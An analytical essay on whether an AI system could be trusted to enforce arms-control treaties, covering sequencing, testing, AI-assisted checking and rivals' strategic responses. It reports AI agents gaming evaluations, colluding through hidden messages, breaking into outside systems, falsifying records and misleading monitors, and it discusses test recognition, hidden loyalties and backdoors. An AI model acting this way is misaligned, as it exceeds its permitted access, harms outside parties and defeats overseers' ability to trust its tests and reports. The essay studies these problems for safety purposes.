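# Building trust in an AI enforcer of international security agreements

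## What a machine enforcer is and why the order of steps matters

A machine enforcer is an AI system that states authorise to detect breaches of an agreement between them and to stop or punish those breaches. It is still a proposal, and its advocates intend it for the most dangerous technologies, especially weapons of mass destruction and advanced AI, where rivals may both gain from mutual restraint but don't trust each other to keep their word.

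Suppose two rival states agree to cap the size of the AI models they train. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power supplied by thousands of specialised chips in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The two states imagined here go further and ask an AI to watch the data centres.

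### Verification, adjudication and enforcement

Say the treaty caps any single training run at 2 × 10²⁶ operations (all figures in this example are invented). The AI works out from power meters and network traffic that 100,000 chips at one site, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, ran at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips performed roughly 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

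Verification means gathering and checking this kind of evidence. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, whether verification can credibly deter cheating depends on how many inspection mechanisms a treaty has, how much access inspectors get, whether the parties or an independent body do the inspecting, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request. An earlier post in AMC Insights (2026) found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras and seals in place at declared facilities. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban runs 337 monitoring facilities. The AMC Insights post infers that AI verification should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with site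 visits as a backup. Software also has an obvious advantage over people in handling a constant stream of sensor data from many sites.

The same post warns that the analogy does not hold for civilian use. Sarin has none, whereas a cluster of AI chips may be training medical models. In the example, the total exceeds the cap only if the chips carried out one training run. Three separate runs of about 10²⁶ operations each would be lawful, as would any amount of computing used to answer customers' questions. Someone has to adjudicate which description fits the evidence, and whether three runs that pass results to one another count as one run under the treaty's text. An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, assumes that the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Such an agreement leaves less room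 for judgement, but it cannot cover every way of arranging a computation.

Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, or physically preventing it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) considers measures ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

The same technical error does more harm at each successive stage. An AI that checks 1,000 data centres once a week and raises one false alarm in every thousand checks will raise 52 false alarms a year. If the AI only verifies, human inspectors make 52 wasted trips. If it also adjudicates, it issues 52 rulings that wrongly find a state in breach, and each may give the other side an excuse to abandon its own obligations. If it enforces, it disables 52 lawful facilities, and a government that loses a data centre this way may well treat the loss as an attack. Missed breaches also do more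 harm as states come to depend on the AI. A state that uses it as one source among several still has its own intelligence services to catch what the AI misses, but a state that relies on it for protection may have let those services, and its means of retaliation, weaken.

A treaty can therefore assign one function to a machine and leave the others to humans. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make binding promises to each other, distinguishes an overseer that only verifies commitments from one that punishes defectors. It suggests that parties with unusual views about what the rules should be would accept the verifying kind more readily, since they need only believe that being able to make credible promises will benefit them. The same reasoning applies to states, though they differ from the AI systems the essay considers.

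Some proposals do without a central machine. *Treaty-Following AI* describes one in which each state would deploy its own AI agents, designed to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. These agents would restrain the state that uses them, but would not, on their own, find a data centre that a state had hidden.

### How the idea developed

The proposal goes back to a group of papers by Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered the possibility that AI systems would design ever better successors, too quickly for humans to deliberate about the process or supervise it. Sceptics of regulation had argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow this down, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation.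 Shulman examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it does not. He also suggested that early AI systems might analyse surveillance data, making it easier to confirm that nobody was secretly developing something more advanced.

The inspector itself appeared a year later in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), which discussed software copies of human brains and the pressures that might produce groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thought such groups could help solve problems of global coordination but could also increase the risk of overriding human values. One use he considered was a trustworthy inspector with unlimited access to a state's secrets but allowed to report only treaty violations.

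That restriction addresses an old problem in arms control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that monitoring a state's compliance may also expose its military vulnerabilities, and the damage to its security can outweigh what it gains from the deal. Human inspectors cannot forget what they saw. A machine that can report only breaches might see far more than an inspector while revealing far less, provided that both sides can confirm that the restriction works.

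In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong explained why the stakes might be higher than in the nuclear case. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and those that lagged behind survived the delay. If AI greatly accelerated research, a state only months behind could find itself many technological generations behind, and the leader might be able to safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. A lead large enough to let a state impose its will on all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. This possibility weakens ordinary treaty enforcement, because a state that cheated successfully might become strong enough to ignore any later sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone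 and take the later steps slowly.

The following year, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a related proposal for an "AI Nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. It would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and would delay more advanced AI, perhaps forever, or until people understood how to develop it well. According to the wiki page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in making advanced AI safe in general. The same objection has since been raised against similar proposals.

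These early schemes did not explain why a state should submit to a machine that its rival controls. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, offered an answer. Two governments may both prefer a compromise to a conflict and still fail to reach one, because neither can bind its own future behaviour. Theorists call this a commitment problem. If the parties could design an AI system together, give it goals that reflect their compromise and equip it with military capabilities, the system could enforce the compromise on all of them. The paper's contribution to the idea of a machine enforcer is having rival parties design the machine together. It calls this proposal speculative, and it is mainly about whether AI-run institutions could last for millions of years, which it considers feasible.

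Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a superhuman AI whose only job is to keep world peace. The major powers would first have to agree on a written statement of the system's duties. They would then need enough insight into its training to confirm that it follows the statement and that nobody has planted a back door. Neyman notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022. Neyman assumes that researchers have largely worked out how to make AI trustworthy, so the objection to Goertzel's nanny applies to his proposal only if that assumption fails.

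One reader who commented on Neyman's post doubted that the machine would change much, noting that powerful parties have seldom deferred to impartial judges even though people with little stake in a dispute were available to serve. Monitoring has a related limit, according to the analysis in War on the Rocks, because verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A machine enforcer might therefore make possible agreements that states want but cannot trust each other to keep, though it would not give them a reason to want an agreement.

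### The sequencing problem

Whether the machine can deliver even that much depends on alignment, which means that an AI system reliably pursues the aims its makers intended, even when nobody is watching and after it gains power. *AGI and Lock-in* states that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. It describes alignment as unsolved, though it expects that enough time and effort could produce a solution. For an enforcer, behavior after gaining power matters most, because promotion from inspector to enforcer moves the system from a weak position to a strong one. Shulman and Armstrong observed that many decision procedures could look benevolent during safety tests, while the system was weak, and cause great harm once it was strong.

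A plan for a machine enforcer has to meet three conditions. The system must be proven aligned before it is given power. No single state may own it. The first two conditions must be met before dangerous capabilities spread too widely for any agreement to control. Each condition is reasonable, but progress on one tends to make another harder to meet.

Proving that an enforcer can be trusted requires careful testing, which is slow, and there may be a deadline. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that by default there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. It also argues that some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that agreements to share power afterwards are feasible only if work on them starts beforehand. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* raises the possibility that, within a few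 years, better algorithms and more efficient chips will let superintelligence be built with so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible and even terrorist groups could build it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would increase this risk, because no treaty can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If the deadline is real, every extra year of testing leaves less time for an enforcer to be useful.

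The need for proof also conflicts with the aim of keeping the system out of any one state's control, because proof that satisfies the builder may not satisfy the other states. They have to rule out a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition planted in training that makes the AI secretly serve one party against the others. To look for one, their experts would want to examine the training data, the code and the model's parameters, but those same materials would help them build a rival system. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore returns at a higher level, because more convincing proof may do more to spread the capability that the agreement exists to contain.

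Shared ownership also takes longer. Joint construction, in which distrustful states build the system under shared control and inspection, requires them to negotiate before anyone starts training it. A single leading state could move faster, as in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, where early winners enforce safety rules. This route meets the deadline but abandons the condition that no state owns the enforcer. The other states would have to accept a monopoly on force and hope that its holder uses it only for safety. Neyman warns that actors who fall behind might prefer drastic measures, such as starting a nuclear war, to seeing an enemy gain a decisive strategic advantage.

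Building the enforcer jointly does not entirely remove the danger, because an enforcer strong enough to stop the most powerful party from cheating would itself hold a decisive strategic advantage, whoever built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He concedes in *What is a Singleton?* that states can turn bad too, but says that a singleton that goes bad takes a whole civilisation with it.

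The conditions apply in full only to a machine that enforces. If an AI merely reports power readings from data centres, inspectors can compare its reports with other evidence and switch it off when they stop trusting it, so a modest level of proof may be enough. This is the main argument for proceeding in stages. The difficulty comes at the handover, when the AI receives authority that humans can no longer easily take back. A good record in work that people could check and reverse may be weak evidence of how the AI will behave when they can't do so.

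The order of tasks follows from these dependencies. Testing comes first and has to account for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. The next step is to decide who builds the system, which depends on what the first builder stands to gain, how rivals may respond and whether they could build it together. A system that passes can begin with narrow verification tasks, and wider authority would have to depend on its record there. States have some experience of extending authority in steps, from aerial inspection and nuclear safeguards (the inspections and accounting of the International Atomic Energy Agency) to the World Trade Organization, whose members delegated the settlement of their disputes and later disabled the dispute system. The power to compel comes last. Any sequence also has to be judged against how fast dangerous capabilities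 spread, because even a sound one is of little use if there isn't time to finish it.

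## Establishing that an AI is safe to trust when the tests need trust too

An AI enforcer would have to pass tests before any state gave it authority, and the people running those tests would probably need help from other AI systems, which would need testing too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly, calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem".

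### The circularity argument

Enforcing a treaty against powerful states takes a very capable AI. Humans cannot check such an AI without help from other AI systems, and the verdicts of those systems are only as trustworthy as the systems themselves. Every assurance about the enforcer therefore depends either on an AI that nobody has checked or on AI systems that check one another in a circle.

One objection to this argument is that enforcement may not need great capability if states keep the job small. For example, engineers can read every line of a program that adds up power readings and compares the total with a treaty cap. This objection weakens as the system's authority grows. A system that has to find hidden data centres, or stop a great power whose own AI is working against it, must be at least as capable as that AI.

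The claim that humans need help is harder to deny. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as the system's honesty in conversation or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about what the system would do in that position. People are often bad at such judgements. In most sciences later experiments expose the mistakes, but an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead someone to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

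The helper may not need to be trustworthy, because people can use work from a source they distrust if they can check the work separately or confine the source. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that the blog post describes, relies on confinement. AI systems about as able as the best human experts would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and refer anything suspicious to people. Authority would pass to AI only around 2040, after roughly a decade of this research. Confinement would help much less with the enforcer itself, which has to be able to act on the outside world.

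Another reply is that trust can grow in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Humans first confirm that one generation of agents is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. That generation then helps gather evidence about a slightly more capable one, which helps assess the next. Humans need to vouch fully only for the first generation, but errors can accumulate over successive assessments. If each assessment had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row all being right would be about 60 per cent.

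Bowkis and colleagues think that such a chain could fail even if no agent schemes. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model also share the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A thousand studies by such agents may therefore provide far less evidence than a thousand independent studies would, and someone who treats them as independent will be much too confident.

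The circularity argument implies that trust has to start from something outside the circle, and that its strength depends on how well people understand that starting point. The argument does not prove that trust is impossible.

### How much a passed test proves

Imagine 1,000 candidate enforcers, half of them aligned and half misaligned. An aligned system passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, so 495 of the 500 aligned systems pass. If a misaligned system passes 10 per cent of the time, 50 of the others pass as well. A state that picks one of the 545 systems that passed has a 91 per cent chance of getting an aligned one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

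P(aligned | pass) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.91

If misaligned systems instead recognise the test and therefore pass 90 per cent of the time, 450 of them get through, and only 495 of the 945 systems that pass are aligned. A pass then raises confidence that a system is aligned from 50 per cent to 52 per cent. The testers see the same result in both cases, so they cannot tell from it which case they are in.

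Adding tests helps less when their results are not independent. If each new test gave a misaligned system an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, about two dozen passes in a row would be as strong evidence as one pass on the better test. But a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. Suppose nine in ten misaligned systems recognise every test and then pass as often as aligned ones do, while the remaining tenth recognise none. Repeated testing can then expose only that tenth, and confidence never rises above 53 per cent, however many tests the designers add.

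Even on the weak test, which misaligned systems fail only 10 per cent of the time, a failure cuts confidence in the system from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Tests that models can recognise are therefore useful for rejecting candidates, though passing one is little reason to accept a candidate.

States may also start from different priors. A rival of the builder might put the chance of alignment at 10 per cent, perhaps because it suspects the AI of a hidden loyalty. If both states reason correctly from the same pass on the good test, the rival will be 52 per cent confident that the AI is aligned and the builder 91 per cent.

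An enforcer would presumably have to meet a much higher standard than 91 per cent. A single test could raise confidence from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent only if it let through no more than about one misaligned system in a thousand. Nobody has a sample of misaligned superhuman systems on which to measure that rate, so researchers have to estimate it from weaker models. That estimate is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider unreliable.

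### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models can tell a test from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. When an evaluation transcript and a real one were picked at random, the models' scores ranked the two correctly between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each company's family of closed models, the newest one did best.

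These percentages cannot be used directly in the Bayesian example, because they measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted and changes its behaviour as a result. Measuring evaluation awareness is also circular, because the method assumes that models answer the questions honestly. A model that concealed its ability would score too low.

There is some evidence that models notice tests without being asked about them. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming. They also cite Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and recorded a rise in such remarks from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning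 it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked on being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. That was probably the right decision, and states that need an assessment of an enforcer might find that an evaluator declines to give one for the same reason.

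### What the 2026 incidents revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

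OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing grade on impossible tasks. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

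The incident is strong evidence that these models would break rules they understood to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that they wanted power or were plotting against people. Greenblatt notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI found that some refused to take part. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That is reassuring about the product, but it also means a test of the product alone could have missed what the underlying model would do.

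The agents were trying to corrupt their own evaluation. For anyone who hopes to certify an enforcer by testing it, that choice of target matters more than the damage. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

People made mistakes too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its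 current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A state relying on a company's tests therefore has to trust the company's procedures as well as its models.

The investigators also had to rely on an AI that itself needed checking. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying but wrote that they "cannot rule out" that it did. They judged that an investigation on this scale would have been infeasible in the time they had without AI help. So humans already cannot do some of the checking on today's models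 unaided.

The researchers could verify some things by hand, such as whether their data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A random sample can show how much data is missing, but it is less useful for interpreting a model's behaviour.

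Anthropic faced similar problems when it assessed four incidents of its own in September 2026. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a security exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a company's database.

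Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation, but later withdrew that judgement because the model had such clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classed 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed the evidence this way in about 1 per cent of its reasoning steps.

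In this incident a model behaved worse because, at least by its own account, it mistook a real situation for a test. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave better in tests than in real use. An enforcer with the same habit might treat a real crisis as an exercise. The habit also makes bad test results harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the situation artificially, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run the model, in its reasoning, correctly treated at least part of the scenario as fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far the rates apply outside the laboratory.

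Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audit had not included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic added such a case afterwards, but an enforcer will also meet situations that nobody thought to test.

Auditors can at least measure how often an audit catches a known flaw by running the audit on a model with that flaw. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit loopholes in how it was scored. In a simplified replay of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did. If the runs were independent, the flawed version would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through ten of them without attacking. The Bayesian example lacks a figure like this, but the figure applies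 only to the flaw that the trainers put there.

### AI systems that align other AI systems

The best evidence that AI can help comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults, including deception and the pursuit of power. Working five at a time for up to 48 hours per fault, they proposed training methods, tried them on small open-weight models and compared results. Software kept one set of test questions hidden from the agents. On all ten faults, the leading method improved performance on those questions, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

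The study compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method won on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the humans. The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise roughly 150 methods, while the humans could not revise theirs. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

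The agents sometimes cheated. A review flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots.

Chen and colleagues answer the circularity argument by using objective tests, rather than a fallible human judge, to decide whether a fix works. This is a fair reply for faults that people already know how to measure. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues. The study suggests that AI can speed up the removal of familiar faults from an AI enforcer, but it provides little evidence that no unfamiliar ones remain.

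### Possible ways out

A formal proof would let people check a result without trusting whoever found it. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, and a short program that people fully understand could verify every step. Astral Codex Ten presents this as Plan A's best case, in which researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove it aligned, or at least willing to accept correction. This is more a hope than an available method, because in the scenario it comes after a vast research effort by expert-level AI systems.

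Even with a valid proof, people would have to trust that the proven statement means what they want. Suppose someone proved that an enforcer never disables a data centre unless a training run there exceeds the cap. The guarantee would still depend on power meters that report accurately, chips that execute the program correctly, and a definition of "training run" that settles whether three linked runs count as one. Proof could usefully make these assumptions explicit, but states would still have to agree on them.

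Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, which may contain information that its words leave out. Li and colleagues cite work that found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of an open-weight model, and other studies that changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering such signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a similar experiment in which an intervention made a model act more as it would in real use. If testers could reliably switch off a model's recognition of tests, a pass would again be some evidence that the model is safe to trust.

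They would need to know that the switch had worked. Anthropic used two tools to read the activations of Mythos 5. One produces explanations in ordinary language, which may include fabrications, and the other only scores single words. The results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic still trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anyone relying on evidence from a model's internals therefore has to trust that the tools read them correctly, and that a signal means the same thing in an enforcer as in the models on which researchers calibrated it. They also need access to the enforcer's parameters, which its builder may not want to give to rivals.

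A third approach is to check an AI with a weaker one that people understand better. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The capability gap was small, with Sonnet 5 at 156 on the study's index and Opus 4.8 at 158. The experiment supports the idea of having each model check a slightly stronger one, but it cannot show how many times this could be repeated before it failed.

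Anthropic's incidents show how a weaker checker can fail. When one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, later reviewed the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless simulation. The rate rose to about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Anyone who relies on a weaker checker is trusting that the stronger system cannot mislead it, even by accident.

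Independently built checkers seem better suited to rival states, because each side could bring its own. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of misaligned systems and each clear 99 per cent of aligned ones. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of misaligned systems get past both, and passing both raises confidence that a system is aligned from 50 to 99 per cent. If instead the second checker misses 80 per cent of the misaligned systems that the first one misses, 8 per cent get past both and confidence rises only to 92 per cent, barely more than a single checker would give.

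Checkers from different companies can still make the same errors, and may well do so if the companies train on similar data with similar methods. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged how much various records of real use resembled tests, and every model rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. States would also have to trust the checkers not to collude, and the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident makes that a practical concern. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which would be one reason to keep the checkers apart until each has reported.

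Despite these weaknesses, independent checking looks the most promising for a treaty, because a state can accept a favourable verdict from its own checker without trusting the builder's. It works well only if the other states have checkers nearly as capable as the system under test, which they will not have if one builder is far ahead.

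## What the first builder gains and how rivals may respond

A state far behind the builder of an AI enforcer cannot test the system properly, yet it has to decide how to respond before the system is finished. Its decision depends largely on what the finished system could do to it.

To stop a great power from breaking an agreement, an enforcer must be able to find the state's hidden facilities, get past their defenses, and disable them even under threat of nuclear retaliation. An enforcer that can do this can also disarm the state and dictate terms to it. The treaty limits how the enforcer may use these abilities, but a rival has to plan for what it could do if its instructions or the government controlling it changed. A state that builds such a system alone therefore appears to be seeking a decisive strategic advantage, even if it only wants to keep the peace.

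*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remain intact. A "strategic monopoly" removes those deterrents too. An enforcer with only subnuclear dominance could police most countries but would struggle to compel a nuclear power.

In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can deliver more than that. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it. The target could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.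 Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. If he is right, the first builder gains less than its rivals fear, but the weakness that makes the enforcer safe in one state's hands also leaves it unable to compel the states that matter most.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI chips to become a main source of economic and military strength. Even if its designers gave the enforcer power only over data centres, a builder that could shut down a rival's data centres while its own kept running would therefore gain a large advantage without attacking any soldiers. The restriction would reassure others only if they could confirm it and the builder's data centres were equally exposed.

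### What a rival can do

A rival can race to build its own system, sabotage the project, attack it openly, accept it, or negotiate. Its choice depends on how much it can see, how far behind it is, and what it believes about the builder.

| Choice | What the rival must be able to see | Lead that favours it | Belief that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | That a project exists | Small enough to close | The builder would exploit a win |
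| Sabotage | Weak points in staff, software or power supply | Large, with the project unfinished | The builder is hostile or careless |
| Attack | Enough sites to stop the project | Too large to close in time | The builder is hostile and will not compromise |
| Accept | Very little | Too large to close, or too small to matter | The enforcer will be impartial |
| Negotiate | Enough to check promises | Small, or open to disruption | The builder's aims are uncertain |

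AI progress of any kind is hard for rival governments to observe. Sarah Kreps notes in her essay for the collection that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress lies in code, data and private computer clusters. She thinks this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster race that governments could observe might be safer than a long one they couldn't see clearly. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety, and because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. Being able to observe the development of an enforcer helps only if rivals can learn whom it will serve, and satellite images of a huge data centre can't show them that.

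Rivals can show restraint more easily when the first builder's lead is small. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, expect the gaps between major powers to be too short and too uncertain to justify dramatic action. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy the result, in which case attacking would be counterproductive. Waiting to copy works less well with an enforcer, because the first one might forbid anyone to build a second.

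Mueller also argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe the technology can do than on what it can actually do. A government unconvinced by Fearon's case for the durability of nuclear deterrence could still attack. But fear doesn't always lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so.

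### When a rival would attack

Suppose a rival's present power and security are worth 50 units to it. It expects to keep 50 under an impartial enforcer but only 10 under a partisan one, and it expects 30 from attacking before the builder finishes. If p is the probability it assigns to a partisan enforcer, the expected value of waiting is:

10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p

The value of waiting falls below 30 when p exceeds 50 per cent, so the rival attacks if it thinks the enforcer is more likely than not to be partisan. The calculation does not include the builder's real intentions, so the rival would attack even an impartial project if it put the chance of partisanship at 60 per cent, because waiting would then be worth only 26.

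Suppose the rival's experts can inspect the system, and an impartial enforcer passes 90 per cent of the time while a partisan one passes 30 per cent of the time. After a pass, the rival's estimate of the chance that the enforcer is partisan falls from 60 to 33 per cent. The value of waiting rises to about 37, and the rival does not attack. If a partisan enforcer could pass 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because its makers had hidden its loyalty well, a pass would lower the estimate only to 57 per cent and the rival would still attack.

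A more suspicious rival, one that starts out 90 per cent sure the enforcer is partisan, needs much stronger evidence. It would hold off attacking only if partisan systems passed inspection at most a ninth as often as impartial ones. Inspection is also risky for an honest builder, since an impartial enforcer fails the good inspection one time in ten. A failure would raise the rival's estimate to 91 per cent and prompt the attack the builder hoped to avoid.

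The timing of the inspection matters as much as its quality. If the good inspection takes place while the rival can still attack, the rival does best to wait for the result. It has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a pass and keeping about 37 units, and a 46 per cent chance of seeing a failure and attacking for 30. Waiting is then worth 33.6 on average, more than attacking at once. If the same inspection happens only after the enforcer is running, the rival can no longer act on a failure, so waiting is again worth 26 and the rival attacks now. A builder that promises to prove its good faith later may therefore provoke an attack that an earlier inspection would have prevented.

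The rival may need proof that the machine is aligned as well as impartial, because the rival also suffers if the builder loses control of it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this, and it would leave the rival with nothing. Waiting is then worth only 29 to the rival, slightly less than attacking, even if the machine passes the good inspection.

The builder can also try to make attacking less attractive. If stronger defences and threats of retaliation cut the value of an attack from 30 to 20, the rival attacks only when it puts the chance of partisanship above 75 per cent. Mueller recommends combining such measures with reassurance, but warns that the two can conflict, because a project cannot be both well protected and reassuringly vulnerable. In the example, a project that looks impregnable may convince the rival that the builder has something to hide, and that the rival must attack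 before the defences are complete.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The rival could also try to stop the project through quiet sabotage. If it expected 40 units from sabotage, it would act on as little as a 25 per cent chance of partisanship. Hendrycks and his co-authors base a theory of deterrence on this temptation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their theory, a state doesn't bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project. They believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

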